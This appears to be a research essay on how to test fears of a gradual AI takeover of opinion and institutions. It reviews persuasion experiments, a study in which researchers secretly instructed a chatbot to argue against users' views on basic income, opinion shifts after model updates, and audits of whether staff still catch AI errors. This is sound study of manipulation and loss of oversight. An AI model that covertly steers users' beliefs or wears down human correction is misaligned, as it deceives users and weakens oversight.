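| **Model updates:** users' opinions before and after a company changes or withdraws a model | Opinions follow the model's new answers | Opinions stay put, or users leave | Slow effects that all models share |
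| **AI-originated movements:** active human members a year after founders and companies stop supporting the movement | Membership holds up or grows | The movement collapses | Whether it has any power over outsiders |
| **Recovery:** time a court, bank or newsroom needs to work normally again after a failure caused by AI | Recovery takes longer each time, as fewer people can do the work | It recovers and adds safeguards | Whether people could reverse a change that nobody saw as a failure |

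Existing studies have begun some of these tests. Chen and colleagues tested Claude, GPT and Gemini in August 2025 and newer versions that November, but they used Grok 4 both times. On the minimum wage, Grok's effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7 points, probably because the second experiment used different arguments and assigned people to them differently. Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, but the margin of error on that 2.8-point change could be as large as five points, so it may not reflect real progress. To find out whether persuasion is levelling off, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment for years and report each new model's lead over the same old one.

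How much a message changes people's views is also a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of eight strategies, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best for changing views but the worst for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a survey could find no change of opinion even when a message had led supporters to act. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, so these experiments don't settle whether AI can get people to do things that demand more of them.

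None of the debating experiments tested AI against AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides use the best models, power could pass to the companies that build them, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. A trial could have people question two AIs, one for a tax plan and one against it, and measure whether their views change on the plan and on whether AIs deserve more autonomy. If views on the plan stayed the same but people became keener on AI autonomy, the sceptics would be right that opposing AIs offset each other on the issue they debate, but wrong that this also offsets a leaning both AIs share.

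Researchers should list new movements as they appear, because a study of only the famous ones would leave out most of the failures. They should also count anyone who pays to run a movement's AI agents as a sponsor.

### An assistant with a hidden agenda

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far a company could shift opinion by quietly biasing a popular assistant. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

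Eight weeks of this moved the share of people who took the chatbot's side by about one percentage point, which could be chance. A single open argument about basic income moved a separate group by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. Four in ten people never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. But people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give it many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it few, and their views shifted no more. A passing remark may be much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the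 tilted chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence that a company could not quickly swing opinion on a policy with hidden remarks. It is weaker evidence about whether a company could shift opinion by slanting what its AI says on many subjects for years.

### What trials leave out

Wardle, Brown and Scales make a broader criticism in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (July 2026). They argue that most trials treat persuasion as a short-term change in one person's attitude and miss the social context that gives a message its meaning. They are writing about AI that corrects false beliefs, but their criticism also applies to most experiments on political persuasion.

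DebunkBot was an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words, and every conversation was different, so it is hard to say exactly what the experiment tested. The transcripts show that some people resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Researchers seldom ask participants beforehand whether they see an AI as an expert, a company's mouthpiece or a naive machine, although this may determine how they respond.

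The criticism weakens explanations of why AI persuades more than evidence that it does. By assigning people at random, researchers can still estimate the average effect of offering a chatbot, however much the conversations vary. Wardle and colleagues accept that trials are valuable and want researchers to add interviews, close reading of transcripts and longer studies. These would help, but a study of individuals would still not show what neighbours learn about each other.

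### A trial of whole communities

Paluck's radio experiment in Rwanda suggests how to fill that gap. The design and numbers below are a hypothetical example.

Researchers first recruit 120 villages far enough apart that stories won't easily travel between them. Residents agree to take part, knowing that AI may have written the stories they hear.

**Step 2. Assign whole villages at random.** Each of four groups gets 30 villages and a weekly drama for six months.

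| Group | Writer | Subject | How people hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI story | AI | Neighbours who keep or break promises | Together |
| Private AI story | AI | The same episodes | Alone, on their phones |
| Shared human story | Professional scriptwriters | Neighbours who keep or break promises | Together |
| Comparison | AI | Health | Together |

**Step 3 measures expectations and cooperation separately.** In each village, 40 adults state their own views and estimate how many of their neighbours would cooperate, earning a small payment for accurate estimates. They then play Ana and Ben's game for real money with an unnamed neighbour. Researchers also count how many people turn up for a village repair day, because people may behave differently in a game than in ordinary life.

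**Step 4.** The researchers stop the stories and repeat the measurements six months later. They also interview listeners about who they thought was speaking to them and what they said to each other afterwards, as Wardle and colleagues would want.

Comparing the shared AI story with the health drama would show whether the story's content mattered, since both audiences gathered in groups. Comparing it with the private version would show whether hearing it together mattered, although neighbours will talk to each other, which will blur the difference. The scriptwriters' villages would show whether AI did better than people. A lasting rise in cooperation from the AI story would support those who fear takeover. The sceptics would have more support if cooperation rose no more than in the health villages, or fell back once the episodes stopped.

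The trial needs many villages because neighbours resemble each other, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 strangers. The usual correction is

effective number of people = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of people measured in each village and ρ is how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, the 1,200 people in each group count as only about 407. If half of them would have cooperated anyway, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. Measuring twice as many people in each village would lower that to about 9 points, while recruiting twice as many villages would lower it to about 7.

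The result might not apply to a whole country, where most people are strangers to each other. Researchers also couldn't ethically send villages a story designed to destroy trust, so the trial would only test whether AI can build expectations, not destroy them.

### A natural experiment around an update

Researchers can study what happens when a company changes its chatbot, even though they can't randomly assign a whole country to use one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 800,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. It measures how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' own messages were, then checks whether the slope of that trend changed suddenly on the days when the site switched to a new version.

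On Qiu and colleagues' main measure, the trend in variety bent downwards at all three switches they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two did so clearly. They call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops happened. For example, people might have brought different tasks to a new version without changing their views.

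A stronger study would start before the update.

The first step is for outside auditors to ask every popular assistant the same few thousand questions each day and record the answers. When a company changes a model, the auditors then know the date of the change, which subjects it affected and which way the answers moved.

**Step 2** is to survey the same people every month about their own views and what they think others believe. Researchers have to set up this panel before a company makes a change, because companies don't always announce changes.

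**Step 3 is to pick an update that changed some answers and left others alone.** A quiet change that lasted for months would be much more useful than the changes to Grok in July 2025. The Decoder reported that Grok told users on 8 July that there were potentially infinite genders, and that by 11 July it said there were only two. xAI changed Grok's instructions again on 15 July, so public opinion had only four days to shift, and Grok was also in the news that week for praising Hitler.

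**Step 4. Subtracting what would have happened anyway.** Suppose users of the updated assistant move 3 points towards its new answers, while users of other assistants move 1 point the same way. The difference is 2 points. If the updated assistant's users also move 0.5 points more than the other users on subjects where its answers hadn't changed, the best estimate of the update's effect is 1.5 points.

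**Step 5 is to check whether opinions return to what they were if the company reverses the change.** A return would strengthen the case that the model had moved them, but the lack of one would prove little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithm for seven weeks made their opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms had found no political effect. The platforms differ, but one possible reason for the different results is that removing an influence doesn't undo its past effects.

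The effect could also be too small to detect. Velez and colleagues analysed 2,566 people but would have needed roughly 5,600 to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. A national survey would need many more, because only some respondents would use the updated assistant.

AI companies could run better tests than outsiders. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that chat logs show realistic behaviour but can't easily show causes, and that companies own much of the data. A company could run a proper trial on whole communities, at little extra cost, by releasing an update a month early in a randomly chosen half of cities.

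### How far one result should move someone

A result should change a person's mind according to how much likelier it is under one view than the other. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Somebody puts the odds of serious risk at 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. Before the village trial, they decide that a lasting rise in cooperation from the shared AI story has a 60% chance of happening if the risk is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. The trial finds such a rise. That result is three times likelier under the first view, so

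new odds = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 mean a chance of about 43%. The person should be much more worried than before but still think serious risk is less likely than not.

If the trial finds no lasting rise, the same person must lower their odds that the risk is serious. They gave that result a 40% chance if the risk is serious and an 80% chance if it isn't, so it would halve the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

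A second trial with the same result would raise the odds from 3 to 4 to 9 to 4 (69%), but only if it didn't share the first one's flaws. It would count for less if both trials used villages eager to please the researchers. People can also disagree about the starting percentages. Someone who expects takeover to come through paperwork might think the trial's result equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change their view. If both sides write down their percentages first, this disagreement will come out before the trial.

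### Telling a slow takeover from ordinary change

Gradual change is the hardest case for any test. Over ten years, young people in some country might lose interest in marriage because rents rose and their friends stayed single, or because their AI companions gradually steered them away from it. Either way, a yearly survey would show the same decline, and people would sincerely say they had changed their minds.

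A better early sign is whether people's opinions change after the models' answers do. If views of marriage changed among users of one assistant soon after its answers changed, but not among people in similar circumstances who used another, rents would be a poor explanation. This sign wouldn't help if every assistant leaned the same way. Researchers would then have to compare places where people use AI a lot with similar places where they don't, and those are likely to differ in other ways too.

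Another possible sign is a loss of variety. Qiu and colleagues describe how it could happen when an AI learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. Users take the answer as independent support for what they already thought, so they count their own opinions twice. In a mathematical model with one AI and 100 people who talk only to it, the group settles on a false belief if

100 × (the AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

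The tipping point comes when trust in both directions is only 0.1, where 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. Real people also talk to each other and check facts, and they may discount a source that summarises millions of opinions, so the actual threshold could be much higher.

AI models may be getting more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in categories such as a language or a dance. In most of the big model families, newer releases gave more predictable answers, though the overall trend was weak and the latest Claude models were an exception. But variety in a culture also falls for ordinary reasons, as when a whole country takes up the same sport, so a drop in variety would be a reason to look closer, not proof of a takeover.

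The clearest test between the two views is whether people can still correct mistakes. Auditors could slip 100 wrong recommendations a year into a bank's lending system, count how many the staff noticed and overruled, and stop the rest before they reached customers. They could do the same with a newspaper's AI editor or a court's drafting software. If the bank's staff caught 80 in the first year and 30 in the fifth, the bank would be losing its ability to correct mistakes, even if its customers were happier than ever.
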